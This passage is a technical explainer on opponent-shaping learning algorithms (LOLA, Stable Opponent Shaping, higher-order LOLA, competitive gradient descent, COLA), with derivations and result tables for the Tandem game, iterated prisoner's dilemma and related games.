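The alignment criterion stops the shaping term from overpowering LookAhead. If g and c point in broadly the same direction, meaning that their inner product g·c is not negative, it sets p = 1. Otherwise it sets

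p = min{1, a‖g‖² / |g·c|},

where a is a constant between 0 and 1 that the user chooses. The shaping term can then cancel at most a fraction a of the LookAhead step, so the combined update still points broadly the way LookAhead does.

The size criterion reduces shaping to zero as the players approach a fixed point. It uses ‖ξ‖, the length of the vector of all the players' own gradients, which is zero at a fixed point. If ‖ξ‖ is below a second constant b, also between 0 and 1, the criterion sets p = ‖ξ‖². Otherwise it sets p = 1.

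At LOLA's resting point in the Tandem game, with α = 0.1 and a = b = 0.5, the LookAhead gradient is 0.533 for each player and the shaping term is −0.533, so under LOLA the two cancel. The alignment criterion sets p = 0.5, which halves the shaping term. The combined gradient is then 0.267, and both players pedal less. As they approach the line x + y = 1, the size criterion determines p instead, and p falls towards zero.

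The two criteria support different theorems:

- The size criterion gives local convergence. Close to a fixed point, p = ‖ξ‖², and both p and its slope are zero at the point itself, so SOS behaves there just as LookAhead does. If the players start near enough to a stable fixed point and α is small enough, they converge to it.
- The alignment criterion rules out false resting places such as x + y = 4/3. If SOS converges at all and α is small, it converges to a fixed point of the game.
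- Near a strict saddle, which is a fixed point where H has an eigenvalue with a negative real part, the players have zero probability of converging to it from a random start if α is small enough.

These results hold for any a and b between 0 and 1 and any number of players, but the losses must be three times differentiable. Letcher never found a game in which SOS with only the alignment criterion failed to converge, but couldn't prove that it always converges. The size criterion fills that gap in the proof.

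The convergence theorem also requires H to be invertible at the fixed point. In the Tandem game all entries of H are equal, so H is not invertible, and players can move along the line x + y = 1 without changing their slopes. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the Tandem game, even though that game motivated it. The theorem about false resting places does apply, and the remaining support for SOS in this game comes from arithmetic and experiments.

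The restriction to small learning rates matters because Willi and colleagues proved that, with the losses xy and −xy, if α exceeds 1, SOS moves away from the origin from any other starting point.

The theorems also do not favour good fixed points over bad ones. One of Letcher's test games has two stable fixed points, with losses of about −3.86 and 0.09 for each player. Across 300 runs from random starts, LOLA pairs reached the better one every time, while naive pairs reached it 48.7% of the time. Since the size criterion switches shaping off as readily near a bad fixed point as near a good one, the choice of b matters in practice. Letcher found that the prisoner's dilemma results depended on a small b, and used 0.1.

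### Experiments with SOS

Letcher ran each method 300 times on the iterated prisoner's dilemma, with 500 learning steps per run and α = 1. The comparison also included symplectic gradient adjustment, a method from *The Mechanics of n-Player Differentiable Games* that adds a correction to counter the circling of naive learners but does not shape the opponent's learning.

| Method | Average reward (standard deviation) | Tit-for-tat score |
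|---|---|---|
| SOS | −1.06 (0.19) | 78.9% |
| LOLA | −1.09 (0.23) | 80.3% |
| Symplectic gradient adjustment | −1.77 (0.39) | 34.9% |
| LookAhead | −1.93 (0.24) | 24.2% |
| Naive learning | −2.00 (0.00) | 20.3% |

SOS matches LOLA, while agents trained with the other methods mostly defect. Letcher and colleagues report the same pattern in the published paper, where agents trained with consensus optimisation, another method designed for stability, also mostly defect.

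Letcher also explains the tit-for-tat score, which Foerster and colleagues left undefined in 2017. It is the share of five situations (the first move and the four possible outcomes of the previous round) in which both players respond as tit-for-tat would. Two players who always defect match tit-for-tat only after mutual defection, so they score 20%, about the same as the score reported for naive learners in 2017.

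These runs used a learning rate of α = 1, so they provide little evidence about the convergence theorems, which concern small rates. In iterated matching pennies at the same rate, SOS and LOLA reached the Nash equilibrium in every run, while LookAhead reached it in 96.1% of runs. Letcher suspects that the rate was too large for LookAhead's convergence guarantee to apply.

The Tandem runs used α = 0.1 and a = b = 0.5, with 300 random starting points around the origin. LOLA's losses averaged 4/9, matching the calculated value, and SOS's averaged 0. SOS also moved away from LOLA's resting points when the researchers started it there.

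Letcher and colleagues saw a similar difference when they trained a generative adversarial network to reproduce a mixture of several bell curves. Both LOLA and SOS learned the mixture, but after 8,000 to 10,000 iterations LOLA often drifted away from it, while SOS stayed. They mention this drift without showing the runs, so it is weaker evidence than the Tandem result, but it suggests that the problem also occurs in games with more than two parameters.

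### Two explanations

Letcher's thesis traces LOLA's arrogance to two false assumptions. The first is that the opponent is naive. A LOLA player that knew it faced another LOLA player would expect its opponent to try to influence it too, and might hold back. The second is that the opponent can react to parameters it hasn't seen yet.

The two explanations call for different fixes. If the problem is the model of the opponent, players need a better one. If the problem is the timing, they should stop differentiating through the opponent's current step, but that turns LOLA into LookAhead and loses the cooperation. Letcher partly defends LOLA's timing. When the opponent's learning rate is small, its parameters hardly change between steps, so shaping the current step closely approximates shaping the next one. Letcher thinks this is mostly what happens in practice.

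In the Tandem game with one LOLA player and one naive player, the LOLA player is right about its opponent's learning rule and still moves off the line of fixed points, x + y = 1. A wrong model of the opponent therefore can't be the only reason LOLA abandons fixed points. But it helps explain why both players lose when both use LOLA, since each counts on a concession that only a naive learner would make.

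The naive-opponent explanation nevertheless became the working hypothesis. Willi and colleagues cite the thesis for the idea that LOLA fails to preserve stable fixed points because its model of the opponent is inconsistent, but the results of their own 2022 test went against this idea.

SOS doesn't depend on which explanation is right, because it doesn't change the model of the opponent. An SOS player still calculates its shaping term as if the opponent were naive, then scales the term down when it threatens convergence. Willi and colleagues describe such adjustments as "ad-hoc corrections" that leave the inconsistent assumptions about the opponent in place. The SOS player's forecast is correct at a fixed point, but only because neither a naive learner nor an SOS player with p at zero would move there. The forecast is still wrong everywhere else. Letcher also tried changing the model by letting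 each player assume a LOLA opponent, and the pair still overshot.

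## What happens when the order of anticipation is raised?

If LOLA's forecasts go wrong because it models its opponent as a naive learner, the obvious fix is to model the opponent better. A player that expects to meet LOLA can differentiate through a LOLA step instead of a naive one. Foerster and colleagues described this variant, higher-order LOLA, in 2017. Willi and colleagues later wrote down the general rule, which they abbreviate as HOLA.

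Write h₁ⁿ for the step that player 1 takes when it uses order n, and h₂ⁿ for player 2's. Both depend on the current parameters of both players. The next order up is

h₁ⁿ⁺¹ = −α∇₁[L₁(θ₁, θ₂ + h₂ⁿ)]

h₂ⁿ⁺¹ = −α∇₂[L₂(θ₁ + h₁ⁿ, θ₂)]

To learn at order n+1, player 1 adds the step of an order-n opponent to θ₂, computes its own loss there, and follows the gradient of that loss. The recursion starts from an opponent that does not move, so order 0 is naive learning and order 1 is exact LOLA. As n grows, the steps may approach a limit, which Willi and colleagues call infinite-order LOLA, or iLOLA. At that limit, each player would assume the step that the other actually takes, so the regress would end.

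A player of order n needs derivatives of the losses up to order n + 1. A LOLA step already contains second derivatives, and a second-order player differentiates that step, so it needs third derivatives. A differentiable game only requires losses to be twice differentiable, which is enough for LOLA but not for higher orders.

Higher orders are also harder to compute. In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, a program can compute third derivatives from the exact formula for the average reward. When players have to estimate derivatives from play, each further order multiplies in another noisy sum. Foerster and colleagues thought estimates of the third derivatives would be too noisy, and tested second-order LOLA only with exact gradients.

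### The test of 2017

To test for an arms race in anticipation, "Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness" adds a second-order learner to its pairings of naive and LOLA learners in the iterated prisoner's dilemma, with a learning rate of 0.5. The table gives the average reward per step of the player named on the left, with its opponent's reward in brackets.

| Player | Against a naive learner | Against a LOLA learner |
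|---|---|---|
| Naive | −1.99 (−1.99) | −1.54 (−1.28) |
| LOLA | −1.28 (−1.54) | −1.04 (−1.04) |
| Second-order LOLA | −1.46 (−1.46) | −1.17 (−1.14) |

In the right-hand column, only the second-order player has a correct model of its opponent. It still earned 0.13 less than a LOLA player in the same position, and its opponent earned 0.10 less. Against a naive learner it did 0.18 worse than LOLA, which is less surprising because it wrongly assumes that the naive learner has foresight.

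Foerster and colleagues concluded that a player gains nothing by going beyond LOLA. They took this as a sign that mutual LOLA is a stable equilibrium among learning rules that follow local gradients, but said they had not proved it. They expected that LOLA could be exploited in some way unless it is itself an equilibrium strategy, and they proposed that future work examine opponents that search globally instead of following gradients.

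The table is weak evidence that the race ends at order 1. It covers one game at one learning rate, and the size of every higher-order correction depends on that rate. It also gives no measure of spread. In the same paper's main experiment, the rewards of LOLA pairs varied between runs with a standard deviation of 0.19, so the gap of 0.03 between the second-order player and its LOLA opponent may be noise, and even the gap of 0.13 would take a fair number of runs to establish.

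The choice of game also matters because two LOLA learners already score almost as much as they would by always cooperating. A more sophisticated player could do noticeably better only by making the other cooperate while it defected some of the time. This is hard to do, so failing at it is weak evidence about games in which LOLA pairs reach poor outcomes. Foerster and colleagues also did not report what happens when two second-order learners play each other, or try order 3. Their experiment therefore tests whether one player gains by moving a single order above LOLA, but not whether two players with better models of each other would do better together.

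### The Tandem game, order by order

The Tandem game of Letcher and colleagues is simple enough that we can answer that second question by hand. In this game, two riders face opposite ways, and LOLA pairs pedal too hard. The losses are (x + y)² − 2x and (x + y)² − 2y, and the stable fixed points form the line x + y = 1. The resting points and losses below come from working through the HOLA recursion from its definition, and Willi and colleagues did not publish them.

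Write s for x + y. Suppose that a player of some order takes the step a·s + c, where a and c are numbers. By symmetry the step is the same for both players. A player one order higher expects the other to take this step, so it expects the sum to become (1 + a)s + c and its own loss to become

[(1 + a)s + c]² − 2x.

Differentiating with respect to x and multiplying by −α gives another step of the same form, with new numbers

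a′ = −2α(1 + a)²

c′ = 2α − 2α(1 + a)c.

The starting values are those of naive learning, a = −2α and c = 2α. Two learners of equal order stop moving where a·s + c = 0, or s = −c/a. As with LOLA pairs, x − y never changes, so each player's loss at the resting point exceeds its loss after naive learning by s² − s.

| Order | Step at α = 0.1 | Resting s at α = 0.1 | Extra loss per player | Resting s at α = 0.3 | Extra loss per player |
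|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (naive) | 0.200 − 0.200s | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 (LOLA) | 0.168 − 0.128s | 1.3125 | 0.410 | 4.75 | 17.8 |
| 2 | 0.171 − 0.152s | 1.122 | 0.137 | 0.719 | −0.202 |
| 3 | 0.171 − 0.144s | 1.190 | 0.225 | 3.158 | 6.81 |
| limit | 0.171 − 0.146s | 1.171 | 0.200 | 1.422 | 0.600 |

The results for successive orders alternate between the two sides of the limit. The number a is how much a player eases off per unit of total pedalling. A LOLA player expects a naive opponent to ease off by 0.2 per unit, so it pushes, and therefore eases off by only 0.128 itself. The second-order player expects its opponent to yield less, so it pushes less. The third-order player then expects its opponent to yield a bit more, and pushes more again. At α = 0.3 the swings are large. The LOLA pair ends up at 4.75, while the second-order pair ends up below the line of fixed points and does better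 than a naive pair, but only because its error happens to be in the opposite direction.

For small α, raising the order hardly helps, because every order from 1 upward has an extra loss of about 2α. In the limit, the extra loss is exactly 2α and the sum is (1 + √(1 + 8α))/2, which is above 1 for any positive α.

In the limit, each player predicts the other correctly. At α = 0.1, this cuts LOLA's extra loss by about half, from 0.410 to 0.200. The rest comes from each player's belief that it can influence the other. Each calculates that if it pedals one unit harder, the other will ease off by 0.146 units, so it counts only about 85% of the true penalty for its own pedalling. But the opponent cannot see the change until the next step.

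### When players of different orders meet

In unequal pairs, the same formulas give a sum s that settles between the two players' own resting sums. The player with the higher resting sum keeps raising its parameter, and the other keeps lowering its own.

If a LOLA player meets a second-order player at α = 0.1, s settles at 1.209. The LOLA player's parameter then rises by 0.013 per step and the second-order player's falls by 0.013, so the LOLA player's loss falls without limit and the other's grows. The second-order player forecasts each of these steps perfectly, while the LOLA player always expects the other's parameter to fall by 0.042 instead of 0.013. The second-order player loses because it correctly predicts that the LOLA player will keep raising its parameter, and lowers its own in response.

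This agrees in direction with the 2017 result, where correctly modeling a LOLA opponent also brought no advantage. In the Tandem game at this rate, LOLA (order 1) has the highest resting sum of any order, so it gains an advantage over every other order, and a player choosing its own order would pick it. But two LOLA players end up worse off than two players of any other order, so the choice of order resembles a prisoner's dilemma.

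The result also depends on the learning rate. At α = 0.3, the second-order player's resting sum is 0.719, below the naive learner's 1, so it loses ground even to a naive learner. At α = 0.1, it gains ground against a naive learner.

### Where the sequence stops settling

The limit in the table exists only for some learning rates α. Close to the limit, each further order multiplies the remaining error in a by 1 − √(1 + 8α). At α = 0.1 this factor is −0.34, so the error shrinks by about two thirds with each order. At α = 0.3 it is −0.84, so the error shrinks slowly. At α = 3/8 the factor reaches −1, and from there on the sequence doesn't converge.

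At α = 1/2, the naive step is 1 − s. From order 1 onward, every odd order has the step "add 1" and every even order has the step "subtract s". Two players who always add 1 increase s by 2 at each step forever, while two players who always subtract s flip the sign of s at each step. Each rule is the reply to the other, so a player who kept raising the order in search of the right one would only alternate between these two rules.

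The quantity 1 + a follows a version of the logistic map, a standard example of a simple repeated rule that can produce chaos. Between α = 3/8 and α = 5/8 it alternates between two values. Above 5/8 it cycles through four values, then eight and more, and from about 0.7 there are some rates at which it never repeats.

At α = 1, Willi and colleagues prove by induction that the order-n step is

2ⁿ⁺² − 2(1 + s),

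which grows without bound as n rises. On the line s = 1, where naive learners stay put, each LOLA player adds 4 to its parameter, each second-order player adds 12 and each third-order player adds 28.

This proof shows that the HOLA sequence can diverge even in a simple quadratic game, but α = 1 is an extreme case. Naive learners in the Tandem game also fail to converge there, because they converge only for α below 1/2. Values of α between 3/8 and 1/2 are more informative, because naive learners still converge but the HOLA sequence has no limit.

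Willi and colleagues also measured the effect with a consistency loss, which is how far each player's step lies from the LOLA response to the other player's step. For a pair of order n, that response is by definition the step of order n + 1, so the loss measures the gap between one order and the next. They averaged it over 1,000 random points with x and y between −1 and 1.

| Look-ahead rate α | LOLA | Column labelled third order | Column labelled sixth order |
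|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 128 | 512 | 131,072 |
| 0.5 | 12.81 | 14.05 | 12.35 |
| 0.3 | 2.61 | 2.05 | 0.66 |
| 0.1 | 0.08 | 0.009 | 0.000002 |
| 0.01 | 0.00001 | 0.00000002 | 4 × 10⁻¹⁴ |

As the order rises, the loss falls at 0.3 and below, stays level at 0.5 and explodes at 1, which fits a threshold of 3/8. The level row at 0.5 is consistent with the two alternating rules always differing by 1 + s there. Expressing the gap in units of α reproduces the published figures and gives a loss of 13.3 at every order from 1 upward, with the scatter that random sampling would produce.

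The table's third-order column seems to be mislabelled and to show the values for order 2. By the formula for α = 1, the steps of orders n and n + 1 differ by 2ⁿ⁺². Squaring this difference and adding up the two players gives 128 at order 1, 512 at order 2, 2,048 at order 3 and 131,072 at order 6. The column lists 512, and its entries at lower rates also fit order 2. The trend is the same either way.

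### The threshold in other games

No learning rate is safe for every game. In the game with losses xy and −xy, the same kind of calculation shows that the HOLA sequence converges when α is below about 0.71. Willi and colleagues tested a one-shot version of matching pennies, in which each player has one parameter, the log-odds of choosing heads. At α = 1, the consistency loss fell from 0.000009 for LOLA to 0.000000004 for order 4. At α = 5 it rose from 0.005 to 0.15, and at α = 10 from 0.06 to 6.56, so the threshold in that game lies between 1 and 5. As with LookAhead, these rates are meaningful only relative to the scale of the game's losses.

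A convergent sequence would matter most in the iterated prisoner's dilemma, since LOLA's main success is cooperation there. Willi and colleagues report results for two look-ahead rates. At 0.03 the sequence appears to converge, with the consistency loss falling from 0.002 for LOLA to 0.00000009 for order 4. But HOLA pairs defect at this rate, as do pairs trained with every other method they tried, presumably because the shaping term is too weak to outweigh each player's own incentive to defect. At a rate of 1 the consistency loss of order 4 is 381, and training diverges.

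The experiments on Stable Opponent Shaping showed that LOLA learns to cooperate with a rate of 1. So of the two rates tried, the HOLA sequence converged only at the one where cooperation did not appear. No results were reported for the rates in between, including the 0.5 that Foerster and colleagues had used, and one of these might give both convergence and cooperation. Someone running HOLA in a new game would not know beforehand the rate above which the sequence stops converging. They would have to compute several orders, each with a higher derivative, and check whether the steps were getting closer together.

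### Competitive gradient descent

*Competitive Gradient Descent* (Schäfer and Anandkumar, 2019) seemed to make raising the order of anticipation unnecessary. It extends ordinary gradient descent, in which each step minimizes a linear approximation of the loss plus a quadratic penalty on large moves. For two players, it replaces each loss with a bilinear approximation, which keeps the mixed term linking one player's move to the other's, and adds the same penalty. The update is the Nash equilibrium of this local game.

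Each player's move must be the best reply to the other's, which gives two equations:

Δθ₁ = −α[∇₁L₁ + (∇₁∇₂L₁)Δθ₂]

Δθ₂ = −α[∇₂L₂ + (∇₂∇₁L₂)Δθ₁]

They are linear in the two moves, so one can solve them together. With ξ for the players' own gradients and Hₒ for H without each player's own block, as before, the solution is

(Δθ₁, Δθ₂) = −α(I + αHₒ)⁻¹ξ.

(The matrix formula in their paper leaves out the leading α, but their theorem about the same update includes it.)

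This formula involves no orders of anticipation, because the players' moves are consistent with each other from the start. It uses no derivatives beyond the second. An iterative solver can compute it without building or inverting the whole matrix, since the solver needs only products of the second derivatives with vectors.

Competitive gradient descent is stable even when the players interact strongly. With the losses xy and −xy, each step divides the squared distance from the origin by 1 + α², so the players spiral inward at any learning rate α. A naive step multiplies the squared distance by the same factor. Schäfer and Anandkumar tested the losses kxy and −kxy at a learning rate of 0.2, and at k = 6 every method they compared diverged except theirs. This agrees with the formulas, by which one LookAhead step at k = 6 multiplies the squared distance by 1.63 and one step of competitive gradient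 descent multiplies it by 0.41. They also trained a small generative adversarial network on data with two clusters. Their method covered both clusters, while the other methods became unstable. Their convergence proofs cover only zero-sum games, in which one player's loss is the other's gain.

Schäfer and Anandkumar also offered an interpretation under the heading "What I think that they think that I think ... that they do". If α is small enough, one can expand the inverse matrix as a series,

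(I + αHₒ)⁻¹ = I − αHₒ + α²Hₒ² − …

"Competitive Gradient Descent" expands its update rule as a series. Keeping only the first term gives each player the best move if the other stays still, which is naive learning. Keeping two terms gives the best move if the other player believes that its own opponent stays still. Each further term adds one more layer of belief, and the whole series gives the Nash equilibrium. The paper states that this expansion "would recover high order LOLA", and that the two-term version coincides with first-order LOLA.

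If this had been right, the regress would have had a closed-form solution. Competitive gradient descent would compute iLOLA by solving a system of linear equations, without third derivatives.

### What the series really adds up

Willi and colleagues proved in 2022 that the claim is false. In the local game each player picks its best move against a move of the other that it takes as given. That is LookAhead, and the two-term series, −α(I − αHₒ)ξ, is precisely the LookAhead update. The proof that the later terms follow the same pattern is short. An order n + 1 LookAhead player takes the linearized step

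fⁿ⁺¹ = −αξ − αHₒfⁿ,

where fⁿ lists the steps that the two players expect of each other. Each round of substitution adds exactly one term to the series. So the series adds up ever higher orders of LookAhead, with the shaping term missing from every one of them.

Willi and colleagues used the Tandem game as a counterexample to the claim about LOLA. Competitive gradient descent gives each rider the step −2α(s − 1)/(1 + 2α). This is zero on the line s = 1, so the riders stay at every stable fixed point. HOLA pairs of order 1 and above move away from these points, so the two methods are different. The step is also not a LOLA response to itself. At α = 0.1 and s = 1 neither rider moves, but a rider that differentiated through the other's step would add 0.033 to its pedalling.

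The claim about the two-term version holds in zero-sum games for LOLA's 2017 form, which coincides with LookAhead there. Schäfer and Anandkumar compare the update rules only for such games. The claim about the full series fails even in zero-sum games under HOLA's later definition. With the losses xy and −xy, competitive gradient descent gives player 1 the gradient (y + αx)/(1 + α²), while the HOLA sequence approaches (y + 2αx)/(1 + 2α²). Willi and colleagues remark in their review of earlier work that competitive gradient descent deals with LOLA's inconsistency in zero-sum games, but their own formulas for this game don't support that.

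The regress of LookAhead models is much better behaved than the regress of LOLA models. Liu and Pavel studied it without the linear approximation in *Recursive Reasoning in Minimax Games* (2022), under the name level-k gradient play. At level k, each player computes its gradient as if the other had already moved to the position predicted by level k − 1. Their level 1 is naive learning, so level k corresponds to order k − 1. Because neither player differentiates through the other's step, each further level requires one more gradient evaluation and no higher derivatives.

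If L bounds how fast the gradients of a two-player game change, the levels provably approach a limit for any learning rate below 1/(2L), and the bound on the gap between successive levels at least halves with each level. At the limit, each player responds to the position the other will occupy after the step. Competitive gradient descent is a first-order approximation to this limit and equals it when the losses are quadratic.

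In the Tandem game, the LookAhead series converges for every α below 1/2, whereas HOLA converges only for α below 3/8. Every order of LookAhead preserves the fixed points for any α, because every term of the series multiplies ξ, which is zero there.

Liu and Pavel designed their method for training generative adversarial networks, where the two networks have opposed aims and cannot gain by cooperating. The missing shaping term matters in the iterated prisoner's dilemma. Willi and colleagues found that pairs trained with competitive gradient descent learned to defect at both the low and high look-ahead rates. At the low rate, so did pairs trained with every other method they tested.

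## Can the regress be replaced by one consistency condition?

The sequence of higher orders is one way to look for two players who predict each other correctly. One can also write down what a correct prediction is and solve for it directly. Willi and colleagues do this with two equations. Let f₁(θ₁, θ₂) be the step that player 1 takes from the current parameters, and f₂(θ₁, θ₂) the step that player 2 takes. The pair is consistent if, at every θ₁ and θ₂,

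f₁ = −α∇₁[L₁(θ₁, θ₂ + f₂)]

f₂ = −α∇₂[L₂(θ₁ + f₁, θ₂)]

LOLA uses a naive learner's step in place of f₂ in the first equation. In these equations, each player differentiates through the other's actual step, so there are no orders and no simpler opponent at the bottom of the regress.

The unknowns are two functions, and the equations also contain their derivatives. The gradient in the first equation expands to ∇₁L₁ + (∇₁f₂)∇₂L₁, with both gradients of L₁ evaluated at (θ₁, θ₂ + f₂). Player 1's step therefore depends on how player 2's step would change if θ₁ changed. This makes the equations differential equations, and nobody has found a general formula for their solutions.

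### Infinite-order LOLA as a solution

In HOLA, the step of order n + 1 is the LOLA response to the step of order n. Suppose these steps converge to a limit h as n grows. If the responses to these steps also converge to the response to h, then h is the LOLA response to itself, which is the consistency condition.

That last "if" needs an assumption about slopes, because a sequence of functions can converge while its slopes do not. For example, sin(nx)/n shrinks to zero everywhere as n grows, but its slope, cos(nx), keeps oscillating between −1 and 1. Since a LOLA response depends on the slope of the other player's step, Willi and colleagues assume that both the steps and their derivatives converge at every point. Under this assumption, they prove that infinite-order LOLA and its Taylor version are both consistent. In the Tandem game and the game with losses xy and −xy, every order's step is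 linear in the parameters, so the slopes converge whenever the steps do.

The converse does not hold. Some consistent pairs exist where the HOLA sequence diverges, and others exist that the sequence never approaches.

### How COLA solves the equations

Willi and colleagues' method, Consistent LOLA or COLA, trains two neural networks whose outputs are f₁ and f₂. Each network receives both players' parameters. The consistency loss of player 1 at a given point is the size of

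f₁ + α∇₁[L₁(θ₁, θ₂ + f₂)],

which is zero if the first equation holds there, and player 2's loss has the same form. Training draws random parameter pairs from a chosen region, averages the sum of the two losses over them, and changes the networks' weights to reduce it. Once the loss has stopped falling, the networks stay as they are. The two players then learn the game by adding the networks' outputs to their parameters at every step.

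Suppose both networks in the Tandem game at α = 0.1 had learned LOLA's rule, 0.168 − 0.128s, where s = x + y. At s = 1, each network would output 0.040. The LOLA response to a player with this rule is 0.171 − 0.152s, which is 0.019 at s = 1. The gap of 0.021 adds to the loss, and training would change both rules until the gap closed.

Computing COLA's loss requires first derivatives of the players' losses and of the networks. Updating the weights requires differentiating once more, so COLA, unlike HOLA, needs no derivatives above second order.

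For games with polynomial losses, the networks had one layer of eight units and trained for 120,000 steps on parameters between −1 and 1. For games in which the parameters are log-odds, the networks had three layers of 16 units and trained on values between −7 and 7. A log-odds of 7 is a probability of 0.999, so this range covers nearly all policies. Training does not constrain the networks' outputs outside the chosen region.

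COLA assumes even more knowledge than LOLA. Training the networks requires both players' loss functions, and each player needs the other's current parameters at every step. A learned rule is also correct only against a partner that uses the matching rule, and Willi and colleagues tested only such pairs. Lee and colleagues note that COLA seeks consistency separately in each game, whereas they train their own update rule to earn an agent a high return over its whole course of learning.

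### The Tandem game has many consistent solutions

In the Tandem game, the players' average loss is s² − s. The stable fixed points form the line s = 1, where this loss is 0.

Suppose that both players use the same linear rule and take the step a·s + c. The HOLA recursion of the previous section computes new values of a and c from old ones, so the rule is consistent if the recursion returns the same values:

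a = −2α(1 + a)²

c = 2α − 2α(1 + a)c

The equation for a is quadratic and has two solutions. At α = 1 they give the rules −½(x + y − 2) and −2(x + y + 1), which Willi and colleagues use to prove that consistent solutions are not unique. When x + y = 1, each player adds ½ to their parameter under the first rule and subtracts 4 under the second. Neither rule has a unique stable fixed point.

To find where such players come to rest, let m be the amount by which player 2's step changes when x rises by one unit. At a resting point player 2's step is zero, so the slope of player 1's predicted loss is 2s(1 + m) − 2. This vanishes at

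s = 1/(1 + m).

If player 1 believes it has no influence, then m = 0 and s = 1, which is a stable fixed point. If it believes that the other will give way, m is negative and s exceeds 1. When both players use the same rule, m equals a, and putting a = 1/s − 1 into the quadratic equation gives

s² − s = 2α.

The left side is the average loss, so two consistent players who share a linear rule rest at an average loss of 2α. This matches the earlier value for the limit of the HOLA sequence, but it also holds at look-ahead rates where that sequence has no limit.

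The equation has one root above 1 and one negative root, and only the larger root attracts the players. At α = 1 the roots are 2 and −1. With the rule −½(x + y − 2), one step takes any pair to s = 2. With the rule −2(x + y + 1), each step triples the pair's distance from s = −1.

Players can also be consistent with different rules. Willi and colleagues did not publish these solutions, but one can check them by substitution. For every α and any number k, the following pair satisfies both equations:

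f₁ = −x/(2α) + (1/(2α) − 1)y + k

f₂ = −y/(2α) + (1/(2α) − 1)x + 2α − k

Here m is 1/(2α) − 1, so the pair can be at a fixed point only when s = 2α. At α = ½, that is on the line of stable fixed points. The table lists all the linear solutions at this rate except one, which comes from swapping the players in the last row.

| Player 1's step | Player 2's step | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.618 − 0.382s | the same | The pair settles at s = 1.618, with an average loss of 1 |
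| −1.618 − 2.618s | the same | The pair moves away from s = −0.618 |
| k − x | 1 − k − y | The pair reaches the stable fixed point (k, 1 − k) in one step and stays |
| −s | 1 | The sum s stays at 1, but player 1's loss rises by 2 per step and player 2's falls by 2 |

In each row both players are right about each other's rule. In the third row each player heads for a fixed position whatever the other does, so neither sees a way to influence the other and neither tries. In the last row player 2 expects player 1 to cancel any extra pedalling completely, so it always pedals harder, and player 1 does give way. The HOLA sequence alternates between the two rules in this row at α = ½. It never settles because both players switch rules together, but if each player keeps its own rule from this row, the regress ends.

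Some consistent pairs also do better than the stable fixed points. For α between 1/3 and 1/2, the players converge to the pair with s = 2α from any start, and their average loss is negative. At α = 0.4 they settle at s = 0.8, with an average loss of −0.16. Here m is +0.25, so each player expects that pedalling harder will make the other pedal harder, and both hold back.

Consistency therefore leaves open whether the players push, ignore each other or restrain each other, since each player's rule can justify the other's. Willi and colleagues suggest that the choice may matter little in practice. Over five training runs on the Tandem game and on matching pennies, the updates that COLA learned had cosine similarities between 0.97 and 1.00, where 1 means that the updates point in the same direction. This shows that their training procedure tends to reach similar solutions, but they do not explain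 why, and two independently trained players might not reach the same one.

### What this did to the hypothesis of 2018

Letcher's thesis traced LOLA's arrogance to a wrong model of the opponent and to a wrong assumption about timing. If the first explanation is right, players with correct models of each other would stay at the fixed points.

The rule −2(x + y + 1) refutes that prediction, because it is consistent and keeps none of the stable fixed points. Willi and colleagues also prove more generally that, at any α, no linear consistent solution of the Tandem game keeps more than one stable fixed point. A linear step that is zero at two points of the line is zero on the whole line, so the players' steps would have to be a(s − 1) and a′(s − 1). Comparing the terms in the first consistency equation gives a = −2α(1 + a′)² and a = −2α(1 + a′ + a′²). Both hold only if a′ = 0. Player 2 would then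 never move, which the second equation rules out.

By the formula s = 1/(1 + m), a consistent pair can keep a fixed point only if m is zero for both players. Among linear solutions, this happens only at α = ½, with the pair in the third row of the table. So even a correct belief that the opponent gives way is enough to produce arrogance.

Wrong models still increase the loss. At α = 0.1, the extra loss for consistent pairs with a shared rule is only about half of LOLA's, but this fraction does not shrink as α falls.

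COLA does not address the second explanation. Its loss L₁(θ₁, θ₂ + f₂) still treats player 2's current step as a response to parameters that player 1 is only now choosing. Cooijmans, Aghajohari and Courville (2023), in *Meta-Value Learning*, point out another false assumption in this loss, which is that each player expects only its opponent to move. They give a fully consistent version in which both players move.

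The same method solves that version in the Tandem game. At α = 0.1, two players with a shared linear rule rest at s = 1.153, with an extra loss of 0.177 instead of 0.200. For small α the extra loss is again about 2α, so repairing this assumption hardly helps. Cooijmans and colleagues acknowledge that their method also fails to preserve the equilibria of the original game.

That leaves the timing as the most likely cause, although neither group tested it separately. Willi and colleagues conclude more cautiously that arrogance points to "a fundamental open problem" of opponent shaping, and they say in their conference slides that infinite-order LOLA solves "part of" the consistency problem.

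If all mixed second derivatives are zero, no player can influence another's learning. Naive learning then already satisfies the consistency equations, so modelling the other players' learning correctly changes nothing. *D3C* (2020) made a similar point about one such game, in which the players' selfish choices lead to a bad equilibrium. It argued that even an infinite series of anticipations would not get them out, because the problem is in the game rather than in how they learn.

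### Stability at large look-ahead rates

Consistency has a clearer benefit in the game with losses xy and −xy, where the hard part is reaching the origin. Its only linear consistent solution is

f₁ = −α(y + 2αx)/(1 + 2α²)

f₂ = −α(−x + 2αy)/(1 + 2α²)

One step multiplies the squared distance from the origin by (1 + α²)/(1 + 2α²)². This factor is below 1 for every positive α and decreases as α grows. The table compares it with the factors for LookAhead, LOLA and competitive gradient descent.

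| α | LookAhead | LOLA | Competitive gradient descent | Consistent solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.990 | 0.970 | 0.990 | 0.971 |
| 0.5 | 0.813 | 0.500 | 0.800 | 0.556 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 0.500 | 0.222 |
| 2 | 13 | 53 | 0.200 | 0.062 |

LOLA spirals outward once α exceeds about 0.87. Willi and colleagues prove that both LOLA and Stable Opponent Shaping diverge above α = 1, while linear consistent solutions converge at every learning rate. Dropping the shaping term would not stop Stable Opponent Shaping from diverging above 1, because it would still have LookAhead's factor.

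The theorem shows an advantage over the two shaping methods but not over competitive gradient descent, which also converges here at every rate. It covers only linear solutions, while COLA's networks could in principle learn nonlinear ones. In the experiments COLA converged, and at high rates it converged much faster than the other methods. Some of that speed comes from larger steps, because α is also the players' own learning rate and the other shaping methods cannot use such large values.

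Willi and colleagues saw the same pattern in a harder game with losses ½x² + 10xy and ½y² − 10xy. There the HOLA sequence diverges above a rate of roughly 0.02, but COLA still converged at 0.1.

Their appendix also tabulates consistency losses for the game with losses xy and −xy, but the entries appear to belong to the Tandem game. At α = 0.5 the table gives LOLA a consistency loss of 12.67, while the formulas give 0.17 for this game and 13.3 for Tandem. The error does not affect the theorem.

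### How consistent the trained networks are

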